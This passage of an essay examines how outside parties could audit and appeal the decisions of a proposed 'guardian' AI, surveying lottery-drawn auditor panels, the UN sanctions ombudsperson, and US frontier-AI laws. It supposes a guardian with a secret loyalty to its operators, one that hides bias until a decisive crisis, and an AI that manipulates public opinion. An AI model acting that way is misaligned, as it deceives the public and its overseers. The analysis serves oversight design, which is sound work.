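Classical Athens drew lots for the auditors who checked officials' accounts at the end of their terms. Choosing a guardian's auditors by lot would make it much harder for the operators to arrange a friendly panel. Suppose the operators have secretly bought a fifth of a large pool of qualified experts, and the parties draw seven at random. The chance that the operators have bought a majority of the panel is about 3%. If any member may publish a dissent, the operators would need to have bought all seven to prevent one, and the chance of that is about 1 in 78,000.

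The calculation assumes that an honest auditor would notice the problem and that the operators don't control the pool of auditors, as they would if only people with their government's security clearance could join. Excluded parties could get round such control by naming some of the auditors, choosing foreigners if they had no suitable experts of their own. The operators could still make the problem hard to notice by limiting the visit to three days, forbidding note-taking, or supplying 10 million documents and the only AI system capable of reading them.

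These auditors could tell the public things that records don't show, such as whether the staff answered questions freely. But a single auditor who dissents might be mistaken, or working for somebody who wants the guardian to fail. A dissent should therefore lead to a second examination by a new panel instead of blocking the guardian outright.

### Appeal

An appeal makes the operators account for a particular decision to someone who can demand the evidence. The UN's terrorism sanctions show how this can work even for a person with no power over the decision. In 2001 the Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and governments froze his assets without giving him a hearing or the evidence against him. Europe's highest court annulled the European measure against him in 2008, partly for that reason. The Council then created an ombudsperson to review such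 cases. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or the Council itself overrules it. The committee removed Kadi from the list in 2012.

The rule about unanimity matters most here because it prevents a single member from keeping someone on the list without taking the matter to the full Council. If removal needed the committee's agreement, any member could block it. A guardian's appeal body could have a similar default, requiring the operators to correct a decision unless several opposed parties agree otherwise.

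Operators could defeat an appeal by delaying it, keeping the decisive evidence secret, or allowing only states to bring one. Because a favourable ruling can't restore a destroyed village, it should lead to both compensation and measures to guard against future errors, such as a new round of paired tests on cases like the one the guardian got wrong.

### What the law gives outsiders today

Today's AI laws show how much companies and governments have so far been willing to disclose, though legislators did not write them with a guardian AI in mind. Three American states now regulate the largest developers, those with revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Six companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord's name is misleading because "super intelligence" here just means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks,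 2026, *AISN #83*).

| | In force | What large developers must do | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | The framework and reports, with redactions; anonymised incident summaries from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same, with summaries from 2028 |
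| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | A summary and redacted copy of the audit as well; incident summaries from 2029 |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | What the companies choose to announce |

None of these requires anyone to test whether a model is loyal to its developer or to a government, because of how they define the risks and incidents they cover. The Californian law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must come from a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight,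 or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. A model's deception can count as a reportable incident if it deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but that category does not cover deceiving others on the developer's behalf.

A secret loyalty could still fall under the law if it made a model evade a user's control and many people died. But the law doesn't require anyone to look for the loyalty beforehand. Its closest requirement is that the company describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, including by insiders. That covers a loyalty that an engineer plants for a foreign intelligence service, but not one that the chief executive has authorised.

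New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) two months earlier used the same definition of catastrophic risk and, like California's law, kept individual incident reports from the public.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest, requiring that the auditor have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, may restrict note-taking and copying, and may redact the published report. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's transparency rules and its own safety framework.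 Nothing requires that framework to mention favouritism, so a company could pass with a model that favours its owner.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that an Illinois act requires large developers to tell a state agency who ultimately owns them. Crypto AG's customers lacked this information about their supplier. The agency will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but apparently doesn't have to name their owners. Private individuals have no right to sue under the act. Only the state's attorney general can enforce most of it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

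*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord promise controls that monitor their models' alignment as well as their capabilities, and that an outside auditor will assess whether those controls work. An auditor could take "alignment" to include secret loyalties, but the terms Mascellino describes don't specify whose aims the model should be aligned to. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

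The federal government reviews frontier models separately, under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June. In September a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to make this framework public, and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Because the framework is unpublished, people in other countries can't use it to check whether Washington asks for anything besides safety, though confidentiality may be sensible when a model can find flaws in other people's software.

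A legislature could close part of this gap fairly easily by requiring the annual audit to include paired tests in which the developer, its executives and its home government are among the parties. The auditor could publish the number of changed decisions without revealing anything about how the model works.

### Evidence that people have to interpret

However good the instruments are, people have to interpret the readings. Officials must decide whether 12 changed decisions are noise, or whether a missing record was a clerical error. Friedman denies that verification can be "trustless", because the parties still depend on inspectors, standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Incentives don't fully solve this. A treaty can penalise hiding a data centre, but an inspector whose government has staked its reputation on the guardian may sincerely read an ambiguous result as harmless.

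The parties can make some of these judgements before they see the evidence. They could agree, for example, that more than three changed decisions in 3,000 pairs will keep the guardian out of service, whatever the suspected cause. Where a count isn't enough, several panels could interpret the same material separately and publish their conclusions at the same time. If the panel named by excluded states found a bias and the great powers' panels found none, the public would at least know that the evidence was disputed.

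Another suggestion is to hold everyone who interprets the evidence to a published standard of honest conduct. This would do no harm, but a dishonest interpreter would sign up to it as readily as an honest one. The objection still mostly holds for the ambiguous evidence from a guardian's internals.

### A guardian that can persuade

A guardian might also shape the public's opinion of it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman asks whether anyone should trust ChatGPT if it recommends a regulation that strongly favours OpenAI. He also points out that falsehoods have been hard to defend partly because few experts will defend them; hardly any scientists, for example, will argue that the Earth is a few thousand years old. Abundant AI labour could produce a thorough and attractive case for almost any position, and an AI set up for propaganda might begin by getting its users to stop thinking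 about that ability.

The company that built a guardian could shape public opinion of it without openly campaigning. It might also supply the chatbot that half the country consults, and people would ask the chatbot whether the guardian was fair. A poll showing that 90% of the public trusted the guardian would then be no better evidence that it was fair than an announcement from its operators.

Shulman thinks voters could learn quite a lot by asking whether they are better off than they were four years ago, but a guardian waiting for one decisive crisis before betraying its mandate would also pass that test.

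The mandate could forbid the guardian to comment on its own trustworthiness beyond publishing its records, and could require the parties to fix the tests before it starts work. Citizens could also consult AIs from several countries. Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding, partly because people may accept an unwelcome fact from an AI that their own side built. A vaccine sceptic, for example, might listen to an AI made by conservatives. This is more encouraging for Americans, who have several domestic AIs to choose from, than for Paraguayans, who would have to rely on foreign ones, any of whose makers might have helped to build the guardian.

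### Dahl's objection

Even if outsiders received all these things and every check came back clean, the work of the political theorist Robert Dahl offers reasons to object. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he examined the idea, as old as Plato, that people with superior knowledge and virtue should rule, which he called guardianship. He accepted that people sensibly leave many decisions to experts. A patient may follow a doctor's advice about surgery, but can still refuse the operation or find another doctor. Under guardianship, people would give up that final control, and Dahl thought no amount of expertise justified this.

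One of his reasons was that political decisions are never purely technical. How much risk of war a country should run to keep its independence is partly a moral question, and predicting wars perfectly would give a system no special authority to answer it. He also argued that people develop a sense of responsibility by governing themselves, and would lose that chance if others governed them, however well.

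The objection is weaker against a guardian AI than against Plato's rulers, because the guardian has a narrower job. It would leave taxes, schools and most laws alone, and people already live under police forces they never personally agreed to. But in a democracy the police answer to politicians whom citizens can replace. Under Neyman's proposal, retiring the guardian would take a consensus of the major powers, whose governments Paraguayans can't vote out.

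The signatories could ask every country to vote on the mandate before the guardian starts work, and again every 20 years. Strong evidence that the guardian protects Paraguay as well as it protects its builders would give Paraguayans a good reason to vote yes, but it would not count as their consent. A country that voted no would still have to live under the guardian, because a guardian that policed only consenting countries could not stop the others from going to war.
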